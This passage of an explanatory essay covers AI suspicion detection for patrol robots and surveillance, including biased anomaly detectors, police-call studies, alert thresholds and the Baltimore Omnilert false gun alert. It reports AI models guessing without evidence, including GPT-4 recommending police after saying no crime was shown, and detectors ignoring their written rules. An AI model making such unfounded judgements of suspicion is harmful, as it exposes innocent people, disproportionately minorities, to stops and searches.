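A detector can also treat a person's appearance as a departure from normal. Zhang and Davidson's *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a one-class detector that learned from photographs of celebrities labelled "attractive" and then had to pick out those labelled "plain". It separated most of them correctly, but the most "attractive" faces were white, and it put many Black people in the abnormal group. Part of that bias came from the people who labelled the faces. The detector expressed their taste as a distance from normal, which made it look much more objective.

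In a broader study, Livanos and Davidson ran both kinds of detector on about 63,000 photographs from two public collections, one of celebrities and one of a wider range of well-known people. Tags on the photographs recorded features such as race, age, hair and hats. For each tag, the researchers took the rates at which each detector flagged people with and without it, and divided the higher rate by the lower. A ratio of 1 means the rates were equal.

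More than 70 percent of the 222 ratios were below 1.2, which the researchers treat as fair. In the wider collection, where about 4 percent of the photographs carried the tag "Black", the ratio for that tag was 1.12 with the autoencoder and 1.35 with the one-class detector. Each ratio divides the higher rate by the lower, so these two figures don't show which group each detector flagged more often. The largest ratio, about 5, came from the one-class detector on the celebrity photographs and was for hats, which a garage's visitors wear every winter.

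Gaps were larger on average in the celebrity collection, probably because it gave the detectors a narrower definition of normal. The one-class detector, which allows for only one kind of normal, was also less fair than the autoencoder. A robot trained in one garage during one season would learn an even narrower definition than either detector.

Of the four factors that Livanos and Davidson tested, a group's rarity had the weakest link to unfairness, so adding more pictures of a rare group may not fix the problem. The strongest link was with how badly the network compressed a group's pictures, followed by irrelevant variation in the background and errors in the tags. The link with compression is partly built in, since an autoencoder's score is its compression error. Even so, an operator can't assume that a balanced training set will produce balanced alerts, and has to count how many people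 from each group the finished system flags. The study used still photographs of famous faces, so its results may not carry over to surveillance video, in which clothing, luggage and movement can all be unusual.

### Watching only the body

Designers can remove much of a person's appearance before the detector calculates a score. Pose software reduces each person to a moving stick figure of joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees. The figure has no face, skin colour or clothes, and changes in the background affect it less. *Skeletal Video Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Mishra, Mihailidis and Khan, 2023), a survey of such methods, describes them as a plausible way to protect privacy, especially in hospitals and community settings.

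Skeleton data still reveals a good deal through movement. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021) reports that classifiers given only skeleton data got a person's gender right 87 percent of the time and recognised the individual 80 percent of the time. Altering the skeletons reduced this leakage with little effect on how well software recognised actions, so a buyer could reasonably ask for that step. It would not help the woman with the walking frame, because the detector flags her way of moving as unusual.

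Reducing video to poses also removes evidence that a guard would need. A man bending towards a car window produces much the same stick figure whether he is holding a key or a screwdriver. If the operator deletes the original video to protect privacy, nobody can find out afterwards which he was holding.

The alternative is to keep the full picture and hope that skin colour makes no difference. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested this by changing only the skin colour of people in videos, which changed some of the models' predictions about what the person was doing. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, almost no pair of skin tones differed significantly. The models may react to appearance without disfavouring any particular colour, or the test videos may not have been realistic enough to show a pattern. Detecting people in a picture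 appears to be less of a problem. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports generally small differences between demographic groups for YOLO11, a recent person detector. Researchers have found larger problems when they asked models to judge the content they were shown.

### Asking whether to call the police

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 928 doorbell videos from Ring's Neighbors app. Each video showed one person. Paid annotators had labelled what the person was doing, and 39 percent of the videos showed a theft or break-in. Each model received up to ten frames per video and answered separately whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called.

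| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening, all videos | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Recommended calling the police, crime-free videos | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The second row is a false alert rate. GPT-4's figures exclude its refusals, which were about four-fifths of its answers to the police question. Gemini gave an ambiguous answer to the crime question in nine cases out of ten, so when it recommended the police, it usually hadn't taken a position on whether there was a crime. In neighbourhoods where white residents were a minority, Claude's recommendations were nearly useless, because it recommended the police for 45.4 percent of videos with a crime and 45.1 percent of those without.

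In one video, a man waits at a front door and looks through some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, but when asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so, saying that the papers looked like someone else's mail and it was better to be cautious. The annotators had labelled the man as a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door.

Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police. Gemini was slightly less likely to recommend it for people with darker skin, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. In a regression that controlled for the person's activity, the time of day and several features of the neighbourhood, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often where more of the residents were white, although the researchers had not given the models the videos' locations. The models may have been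 responding to the houses or the street.

This neighbourhood effect is less clear in the raw figures. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 65 percent of the time in majority-white neighbourhoods and 52 percent elsewhere. Darkness had a larger and more consistent effect, raising the chance of a recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points in all three models. Together, the factors the researchers measured explained only 10 to 37 percent of the variation in the answers, so an operator could not have used them to predict reliably what these models would flag.

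### Judging without evidence

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It showed each model 1,505 cropped photographs of faces and asked questions about hiring, healthcare and the law. One of the legal questions was whether the person looks suspicious in a public place, with the choices "Yes", "No" and "Cannot tell". The right answer is "Cannot tell", because a face alone gives no evidence either way.

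The researchers call an answer sound if it follows the evidence stated in the question or, where there is none, declines to judge. *Soundness*, the share of sound answers, averaged 60 percent on the legal questions, ranging from 86.4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 7.0 percent for Llama-3.2-Vision. Without the two weakest models, the average would have been about 75 percent. The other 40 percent of answers were not all accusations, because "No, not suspicious" can also be unsound.

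A model can treat groups equally and still be completely unsound. Suppose a model looks at 100 Black faces and 100 white faces and must label each person a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. If it labels 30 people in each group criminals, the gap between the groups is zero, but all 200 answers are guesses. Llama-3.2-Vision gave unsupported answers to 99 percent of questions about a person's role or status that a face could not settle, and that rate differed by less than one percentage point between groups. It would have passed a test that compared only those rates, but the rate of its adverse answers differed between groups by an average of 6.2 percentage points, the largest gap of the eight models. On the healthcare questions, for example, it gave adverse answers about 58 percent of men and 46 percent of women.

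A gap that is small in percentage points can also be large in relative terms. On the healthcare questions, another model, InternVL3, gave adverse answers for 0.1 percent of Asian people and 0.9 percent of Black people. The gap is 0.8 percentage points, but the second rate is nine times the first.

A patrol robot films what people do as well as their faces, and knowing what a person did might keep a model from guessing. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, offer indirect evidence that it does. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate the urgency of transcripts of invented emergency calls on a five-step scale. Most transcripts came in two versions that differed only in whether they mentioned one characteristic, such as Islamic dress or the suspect being Black. For gender, one version had a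 man and the other a woman.

Bias appeared when the call left the seriousness of the incident unclear, and largely disappeared when the events were clear. It was largest for religious appearance. Gender mattered more in Mandarin and race mattered more in English, so a test in one language may not be valid in another. In some scenarios, the bias went against the stereotype. One ambiguous scenario was a man with a backpack standing near a monument for 30 minutes. A suspicion detector would mostly have to judge scenes like this, because an obvious crime such as a stabbing doesn't require a judgment about suspicion.

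### Giving the model a written rule

An operator can replace the open question with a rule, and researchers have recently tried several ways to do this. *MoG-VLM* (2026) divides the work between two models. The first describes the video frames in words, and the second uses a written list to classify the description as normal or anomalous. A person can check the description against the frames. The list is less helpful, because one of its entries is "suspicious behavior", which it explains with examples that include "inappropriate running". The second model still has to judge when running is inappropriate, so it could again flag joggers as suspicious.

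The wording of a prompt can also act as a threshold. In *TAU-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for video models, the prompt instructs the model to prefer "Abnormal" when it is uncertain and sees any sign of danger, conflict or rule-breaking. It also forbids choosing "Normal" only because the video is ambiguous. This wording may suit a test of how many anomalies a model can find, but in a car park the same wording would send a guard to many unclear scenes, even if the city had chosen a high numerical threshold.

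*AgenticVAU* (2026) handles uncertainty better. Its software first describes the scene, then writes rules for judging it and lists the evidence that would support or contradict each rule. For a suspected car accident, visible contact between the vehicles supports the rule, and a clear view of them passing without contact contradicts it. If something blocks the view, the rule stays unresolved. A staff member would need to approve such rules before a patrol robot used them, because otherwise the software would be setting its own definition of "suspicious".

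Even a good rule is useless if it doesn't affect the model's output. Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, call this problem "definition blindness". They tested LaGoVAD, a detector that lets users describe in words what it should look for, against a part of the same system that never receives the description. On a test designed for changing descriptions, the full system scored 85.9 out of 100 and the part scored 84.7.

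The problem had not shown up in the test because most of the comparisons were between incidents and ordinary footage. Suppose 96 percent of the comparisons are of this kind and a detector gets 90 percent of them right. In the other 4 percent, it has to tell the requested incident from a different one, and it gets half right by guessing. Its total score is 0.96 × 90 + 0.04 × 50 = 88.4 percent, which is high even though the detector doesn't follow its instructions.

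When Song and Lee removed the ordinary footage, LaGoVAD scored between 41 and 49, below the 50 expected from guessing. General vision-language models scored up to 71. But in 43 real videos that contained several kinds of incident, giving those models the right description instead of a wrong one barely helped and sometimes hurt. The researchers' method for comparing descriptions with each other did much better. The general models were small, so larger ones might follow a rule more closely.

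An operator can test whether the written rule affects the alerts without knowing how the model works. The operator can run the same week of video through the system twice, first with a rule about people trying car doors and then with a rule about fires. If both runs flag the same clips, the written rule has little effect on the alerts.

### Suspicious journeys

A model can also search records of where vehicles have been for suspicious movements. Flock, an American company, runs a national network of number-plate cameras and stores the sightings in a database that police can search. In February 2025 it announced a feature that alerts police when "suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". It also offers searches for vehicles that often appear together or turn up in several places.

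In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that police used to look up a vehicle because they already had a reason to suspect it, while these tools produce the suspicion themselves. Outsiders don't know what logic or training data the company uses, or how often it is wrong. If the software learned from past criminal records, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood could make a driver look suspicious. Stanley also doubts that any known travel pattern is typical of criminals without also fitting far more innocent people.

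In the announcement that Stanley quotes, Flock argues that human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised shop theft often cross state lines, and that these alerts help investigators uncover the networks behind them. That may well be true of the crimes, but it doesn't show that most people who make such journeys are criminals. Lorry drivers and separated parents who live in different states also cross the same border repeatedly. And software that searches billions of sightings for many patterns will find some matches by chance.

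The phrase "suspect vehicles" could mean vehicles that officers are already investigating or vehicles that the software picks out because of their journeys. Stanley's main objection applies only to the second meaning, since under the first the alert just adds information to an existing case. On its product page, Flock invites police to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states", which suggests the second meaning. A police department could find out before buying by asking whether a car that no officer has entered into the system can trigger an alert.

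In *Flock expands pre-crime policing from air travel to road travel*, the advocacy site Papers, Please! compares Flock's tools to the US government's scoring of airline passengers from their reservations. It argues that a flag from an AI system gives police weaker legal grounds than one from a simple algorithm, because nobody can say which inputs produced it. This is a good objection to a learned score that comes without reasons, but a weaker one to a rule such as "seen in three states within a week", which anyone can read and check. The problem with such a rule is that driving through three states is legal and doesn't point to any particular crime.

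### Whose reasons can be checked

The table compares the designs by what a guard or officer could verify after an alert.

| Design | Reason that comes with the alert | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector using full video | A score and the clip | What the clip shows, but not why it scored highly |
| Anomaly detector using body pose | A score and a moving stick figure | The movement, but not objects or surroundings |
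| Vision-language model with an open question | An explanation in words | Any facts it states, but not its guesses about intentions |
| Vision-language model with a written rule | The rule, the act and the time | Whether the act happened; whether the model follows the rule needs a separate test |
| Travel-pattern alert | Plates, places and times, if the vendor reveals the pattern | The sightings, but not the purpose of the journey |

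People can easily overrate a model's written explanation. GPT-4 gave a fluent reason for calling the police about the man at the front door, but it was guessing that the papers he held were someone else's mail. A resident could check only that he was holding papers. A model may also give a plausible explanation that played no part in its answer.

### Separating what happened from whom to tell

In the best of these designs, the model would only describe what happened. It would write a short record of acts, times and places, including anything it could not see and any sign of an innocent explanation. A rule that the city wrote beforehand would then determine, from that record alone, whether anyone should be told.

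For the man in the car park, the record might read: "1:40 a.m. Adult stands between two cars and bends towards a side window for 90 seconds. Hands not visible. No door handle pulled." A rule that requires someone to pull three door handles would not trigger an alert. If he turns out to be a thief, the city can check whether the model missed something or the rule was too narrow. If the city had only asked the model a question such as "Is this suspicious?", it could not tell a factual mistake from a bad policy.

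Guey and colleagues' findings also support this arrangement, because the models showed little bias when events were clear. But asking two questions isn't enough alone. Jain and colleagues also asked two, but each model answered both from the same pictures, and its answer about the police didn't have to depend on its answer about the crime. If the second step can read only the record, a neighbourhood's appearance can affect the outcome only by affecting the record.

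It could still do that through its choice of words. In the doorbell study, some phrases were more typical of answers about neighbourhoods where white residents were a minority, such as "casing the property" in Gemini's answers and "lurking near someone" in Claude's. Both phrases contain a judgement about intent. A city should therefore limit the record to a fixed vocabulary of acts, such as "stands", "bends" and "pulls handle".

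The strongest practical objection is that models still make mistakes about what happened. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested several systems on 27 publicly released videos from British police body cameras. The systems reported events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser. Depending on the system, 14 to 30 percent of the reported events lacked adequate support in the recording. The rate was 14 percent for the system built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only slightly lower for the best system, which was the researchers' own.

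Body-camera footage is shaky and often chaotic, and news outlets had published most of these videos, sometimes after editing them. A fixed camera in a quiet garage should be easier to interpret. But no city should act on such a record without checking the video. Each statement in the record should link to the few seconds of video it describes, so that a guard can see whether the man pulled a door handle. Checking would catch events the model invented, but not events it missed.

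Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, object more fundamentally that facts and judgement may not separate cleanly. They wrote simple rules about clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. One group of people looked at pictures or comments and reported only whether certain features were present, such as a large dog, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the picture or comment broke it.

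The first method found more violations in all four settings. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference remained when the first group was told what the question was for. Models trained on the first group's labels also found more violations than people did. The researchers conclude that judging a violation is a single process that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule.

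A two-step robot would probably have the same tendency and flag people whom a guard would leave alone. This is a good reason to use the rule only to bring clips to a guard's attention, and to have guards judge a sample of clips directly so that the city can see where the rule is too strict. It is a weaker reason to return to unaided judgement, because the operators whom Norris and Armstrong observed judged scenes as a whole and watched more than a third of their targets for no obvious reason. When a guard overrules the rule, he may be showing common sense or favouring people who look like him. With a record of what each person did, a supervisor can compare cases to find out which.

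The rule will also miss crimes that nobody foresaw. An anomaly detector could help by picking out unusual clips, which staff would check each week for acts that belong on the list. They would do this at a desk, days after the events, so nobody would be stopped just for being unusual.

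## Setting the alert threshold

Whether a city writes a list of suspicious acts or trains a model, it has to decide how strong the signs must be before a robot raises an alert. The right threshold depends on how common the offence is and on what happens to the people the robot flags.

### Why most alerts about rare offences are false

Suppose the imaginary city sends robots through all its car parks. In a year they pass 100,000 people, of whom 20 are breaking into cars. The robots flag 90 percent of the thieves (the *detection rate*) and 1 percent of everyone else. They therefore flag 18 thieves and about 1,000 innocent people, so the hit rate is 18 in 1,018, or about 1.8 percent.

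Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same result:

hit rate = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alert rate)

The top of the fraction is the share of all passers-by who are thieves and trigger an alert. The bottom is the share who trigger an alert, whether or not they are thieves. With the car-park figures, the calculation is (0.0002 × 0.9) / (0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.01) = 0.018.

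The alert is still informative, because a thief is 90 times as likely as an innocent person to trigger one. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 90, but the odds started at about 1 to 5,000, so they only rise to about 1 to 56. Pollanen warns in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) that analysts often see a tiny false alert rate and conclude that anyone the system flags is probably guilty, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

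If the city wanted a hit rate of 30 percent, close to the average judges gave for reasonable suspicion, the robots could flag only 42 innocent people along with the 18 thieves. The false alert rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.04 percent without the robots missing any more thieves. Raising the threshold alone is unlikely to achieve this, because some thieves also have low scores.

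A hit rate measured in one place may not hold in another. In the garage where two of 400 visitors were thieves, the rule about trying several car doors flagged one thief and one innocent person, for a hit rate of 50 percent. If the rule were just as accurate across the whole city, catching half the thieves and flagging one in 398 innocent people, it would flag 10 thieves and about 250 others, for a hit rate of about 4 percent.

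The city can also improve the hit rate by running the robots only where and when thefts are most common. If 15 of the 20 thieves come at night, when only 10,000 of the 100,000 people pass, the original system would have a hit rate of about 12 percent at night. All the false alerts would then fall on people who use the car parks at night, many of whom may be shift workers.

### Rules that count coincidences

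A threshold can look much stricter than it is when a system adds up many weak indicators. Pollanen imagines a database with 1,000 indicators, such as visits to places where crimes have occurred. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵, which is practically zero. But the system flags people for matching any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average (1,000 × 0.005). The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, gives the chance of reaching the threshold:

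P(X ≥ m) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λʲ / j!, summed from j = 0 to m − 1

X is the number of matches, λ is the average number for an innocent person, and m is the threshold. With λ = 5 and m = 15, an innocent person has a 0.0226 percent chance of reaching the threshold. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

Suppose that cameras cover one neighbourhood twice as heavily, so that its innocent residents match 10 indicators on average instead of five. The same formula gives each of them about an 8 percent chance of a false alert, or 83,000 people per million. That is about 370 times the risk for people elsewhere who behave the same way.

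Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but can widen the relative gap between groups. Pollanen illustrates this with US census data and 15 indicators that have nothing to do with crime, such as high income and long working hours. On average, Asian and Pacific Islander men matched the most indicators and Black women the fewest. At a threshold of three matches, the system would flag 70 percent of those men and 17 percent of those women, a ratio of about four. At six matches, it would flag 19.5 percent and 0.6 percent, a ratio of about 30.

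Adjusting thresholds can largely remove such disparities, so Pollanen's conclusion that only equal surveillance can remove them is slightly too strong. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, requiring 23 matches in the heavily watched one would reduce its residents' risk to about 0.03 percent, close to everyone else's. But watching both neighbourhoods equally would be simpler. With separate thresholds, the city would need to know how heavily it watches each person, and offenders from the heavily watched neighbourhood would also need 23 matches before the system flagged them.

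The calculation assumes that a person's matches are independent, but someone who works nights beside a busy bar may match many location indicators for that one reason. Such clusters generally make high counts more common. In the census data, 5.9 percent of people matched at least six indicators, compared with the 3.7 percent the Poisson formula predicts. Pollanen also assumes that different people's matches are independent, but a football match or a closed road can change thousands of routines on the same day, so false alerts may come in bursts. He had no data from a working surveillance system, so he could show how such rules can fail but not how often they do.

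A fixed threshold can also become too low as a system collects more data. In another of Pollanen's examples, a border system starts with 100 indicators, each with a 1 percent chance of an innocent match, and flags people who match at least five. At first it flags about 0.4 percent of innocent travellers. If the number of indicators grows by 50 percent a year, after four years innocent travellers match five on average, and the system flags more than half of them. A city should therefore recalculate its threshold whenever it adds a data source.

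### Weighing a miss against a false alert

To choose a threshold, the city can estimate what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed theft costs $600 and any response to a correct alert prevents the theft. A false alert costs $1 if a guard only checks the video, $10 if the guard walks over, and $500 if the police stop an innocent person. The table shows the total cost of mistakes at three thresholds and with no alerts. All the figures are invented, and the lowest cost in each column is in bold.

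| Threshold | Thieves missed | Innocent people flagged | Guard checks video | Guard walks over | Police stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 | **$2,200** | $11,200 | $501,200 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 200 | $3,800 | **$5,600** | $103,600 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 20 | $7,220 | $7,400 | $17,200 |
| No alerts | 20 | 0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | **$12,000** |

The best threshold depends on how people respond to an alert. It is 0.5 if a guard only looks at the video and 0.7 if the guard walks over. If every alert leads to a police stop, the city would do better to turn the system off, even though nearly 30 percent of alerts at the highest threshold are correct.

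The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. If p is the probability that the person is a thief, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alert, a response is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). That threshold is about 0.2 percent for checking the video, 1.6 percent for walking over and 45 percent for a police stop.

The rule applies to the extra alerts that a lower threshold produces, and their hit rate can be much lower than the average. Moving from 0.7 to 0.5 catches four more thieves and flags 800 more innocent people, so only about 0.5 percent of the extra alerts are correct. The average hit rate at 0.5 is 1.8 percent, but the extra alerts are accurate enough only to justify looking at the video, not sending a guard.

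The rule also requires a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one, so the operator has to check past alerts to see how often those at each score were justified. A score is *calibrated* if, in every group, about 20 percent of cases scored at 20 percent turn out to be justified, and likewise for other scores.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, derive a similar rule for judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Under this rule, a judge detains a defendant when the probability of a violent crime exceeds the burden of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. They call the result "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects. With a patrol robot, one such effect might be that residents lose trust in the police and stop reporting crimes.

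The hardest part is agreeing on how much harm each kind of error does. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Under the rule above, those ratios put the threshold anywhere from 28 percent down to about 6 percent. A missed theft harms the car owner, while an innocent visitor bears most of the harm of a mistaken police stop. A city that counts only its guards' wages when it weighs false alarms leaves out the harm to visitors and will set the threshold too low.

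A false alert also becomes more costly when it makes guards less likely to answer the next one, which may be correct.

### How many innocent people the system troubles

The number of innocent people troubled for each offender found is easy to understand. If a guard approached everyone the original system flagged, that number would be about 56. But it doesn't measure the system's burden on a city as a whole. In *Hassle*, Bambauer (2015) measures that burden with the hassle rate, the share of innocent people who are stopped or searched.

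She imagines that police in Boston have a profile that catches every offender but is right only one time in three. For the 403 murder cases she counts in a year, police would stop about 806 innocent people, or 0.13 percent of the city. For nearly 90,000 theft cases, they would stop about 180,000 innocent people, which she puts at 28 percent. Police stop two innocent people for each offender in both cases, but an innocent resident is more than 200 times as likely to be stopped when the profile is for theft. So a hit rate that is acceptable for a rare crime may be unacceptable for a common one.

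New York's police stops show the difference. In 1997 and 1998, a special police unit made 45,000 stops, and 21 percent led to an arrest. Bambauer calculates a hassle rate of about 0.5 percent for those two years. In 2010 and 2011, the city's police made nearly 1.3 million stops, and about 6 percent led to an arrest. The average resident's chance of being stopped was over 16 percent. Both calculations assume that each stop involved a different person and that stops were spread evenly over the population, so they understate the burden on the neighbourhoods where police made most of them.

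Repeated stops matter because, as Bambauer notes, frustration and distrust grow faster than the number of stops. A robot that patrols the same garage every night could easily stop the same person repeatedly. A commuter with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alert on each of 250 visits a year has a 92 percent chance of at least one false alert that year. In practice, the same people would probably trigger alerts repeatedly. A detector that reacts to slow walking could flag a woman with a walking frame every evening while never flagging most other commuters.

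Bambauer suggests that police could reduce hassle by acting on a random sample of alerts, as long as the hit rate is high enough to justify each stop. Her example is software that reliably detects drug sales on security cameras but would cause too many stops if police ran it across a whole city. Random selection spreads the burden more fairly than letting officers choose whom to pursue. But it doesn't help with a system whose hit rate is 1.8 percent, because almost everyone in the sample would be innocent.

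### One threshold or several

A single threshold can produce different false alert rates for different groups. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups visit the car parks, with 10 thieves in group A and 20 in group B. The system catches 90 percent of the thieves in each group, and 30 percent of the people it flags in each group are thieves.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves flagged | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
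| Innocent people flagged | 21 of 9,990 | 42 of 9,980 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 30% |
| False alert rate | 0.21% | 0.42% |

An alert means the same thing for both groups, but an innocent member of group B is twice as likely to trigger one. Chouldechova shows that this follows from the arithmetic:

false alert rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − hit rate) / hit rate × detection rate

If the base rates differ while the hit rates and detection rates are equal, the false alert rates must differ. To lower group B's false alert rate to 0.21 percent and keep the hit rate at 30 percent, the city would have to catch only nine of that group's 20 thieves. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives two exceptions to this result: equal base rates, and a system that perfectly separates the guilty from the innocent. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016)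 proves a similar conflict between calibration and giving both groups the same average score among innocent people and the same average score among guilty people.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The company replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova examined, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, the score could not treat the two groups equally on both measures.

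Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a single threshold prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions and holds every defendant to the same standard. In the Florida data, a single threshold that detained 30 percent of defendants would have jailed 32 percent of the Black defendants who committed no further violent crime and 14 percent of the white ones. With separate thresholds that equalised those rates, released defendants would have committed an estimated 7 percent more violent crime. Both results rely on arrests as the measure of crime, so uneven policing could distort them.

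Equalizing false alert rates can also harm innocent people in one group without helping those in the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a single threshold produces false alert rates of 26.7 percent in one group and 9.3 percent in another. Lowering the second group's threshold makes the rates almost equal, but only by flagging many more innocent people in that group, whose rate rises to 26.9 percent. The lower threshold does catch more of the second group's offenders.

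An operator can lower the false alert rate without flagging fewer innocent people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate falls when more low-risk people are included in the calculation. If the city's robots also patrolled at lunchtime and passed another 100,000 shoppers without flagging any of them, the false alert rate would halve, but the robots would still flag the same 1,000 innocent people.

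Using the same threshold for everyone doesn't guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and jails anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30 percent. In both groups, 20 percent of defendants reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, yet only Black defendants go to jail. A patrol robot could produce a similar result by accident if its camera captured useful detail about some people and little about others.

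For a patrol robot, a single threshold for everyone is the better starting point. Separate thresholds would require the software to guess each passer-by's race or sex and apply a different standard of suspicion, which would be hard to reconcile with the legal limits on using those characteristics. If false alert rates differ between groups, the city should look for the cause. It can change the routes if patrols are uneven, and it can remove a sign of suspicion that mostly flags innocent people from one group. A real difference in base rates might explain the remaining gap, but the operator needs evidence of it from sources other than its own alerts.

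### A threshold that British police raised and lowered again

The impossibility result does not account for every difference in error rates between groups. British police use face recognition to search a national database for people who resemble a suspect. When the software proposes the wrong person, it has matched faces incorrectly, and different crime rates do not explain why this happens more often for some groups.

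According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, testers found that the false positive rate at a lower threshold setting was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. For Black women it was 9.9 percent.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and reduced it significantly by ordering a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent, the news site DESIblitz reports, citing the Guardian.

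That drop alone doesn't show that the higher threshold was a mistake. The police would also need to know how many of the lost matches were correct and how many innocent people the higher threshold had spared. If most of the lost matches were wrong, the change did little harm to investigations.

The harm from a wrong match also depends on what officers do with it. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and required further enquiries before they acted on it. A low threshold might be tolerable if officers always made those enquiries, but it is much more dangerous if some treat a match as grounds for arrest.

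## Deciding what happens after an alert

The same alert can lead to a glance at a screen or to officers with drawn guns. A threshold determines only when the alert appears, so the operator also needs a written rule for what people may do about it. The rule can require stronger evidence for each escalation.

### A ladder of responses

| Response | Evidence required | Who decides | What an error costs the person flagged |
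|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | The software detects an act on the city's list | The software | A record that someone may later misuse |
| Closer look | The act is still going on | The software, for a fixed time | A few minutes of closer filming |
| Human review | The score exceeds the threshold | The software sends the clip to a trained reviewer | A stranger studies the video |
| Spoken warning | The reviewer sees the act in the clip | The reviewer | Embarrassment or fright, perhaps in front of others |
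| Guard sent | The reviewer sees the act and finds no innocent explanation | The shift supervisor | Questions, lost time, perhaps an order to leave |
| Police called | A named person has seen signs of a particular offence or an immediate danger | The supervisor, or anyone who sees the danger | A possible search, arrest or injury |
| Stop | Reasonable suspicion, from facts the officer can state | The officer at the scene | Loss of liberty, and in the worst case death |

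Each escalation should require new evidence. If the reviewer has watched the clip and is still unsure, the original alert can't justify sending a guard, because nobody has learned anything since it arrived. The evidence also has to be stronger when the potential harm is greater, as with the threshold.

The man between the two cars shows why the lower steps are useful. The robot could stop and film him for another two minutes while a reviewer asks through the loudspeaker whether he needs help. A man who has locked his keys in his car will probably say so, while a thief will probably leave. The reviewer would learn more from either reaction than from a higher score, and the question would barely bother an innocent man. He would be more bothered by "You are being recorded, leave the area", and the reviewer would learn less from his response.

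A visible gun or an assault in progress justifies skipping the warning and the guard. Human review still seems worth keeping, even though seconds may matter, because a case in Maryland suggests that it needn't cause much delay. The same case suggests that a correct review is useless if the result doesn't reach the people who act.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that scans video from more than 7,000 existing cameras for guns. On October 20, 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), with details that Maryland's inspector general for education and the students' lawyers added later.

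- *7:04 p.m.* Omnilert issued the alert. The students' lawsuit says that the software gave a 90 percent probability of a firearm and that the company's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. The notification went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, as The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported.
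- *7:05 to 7:06 p.m.* Two school safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- *7:17 p.m.* The school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct.
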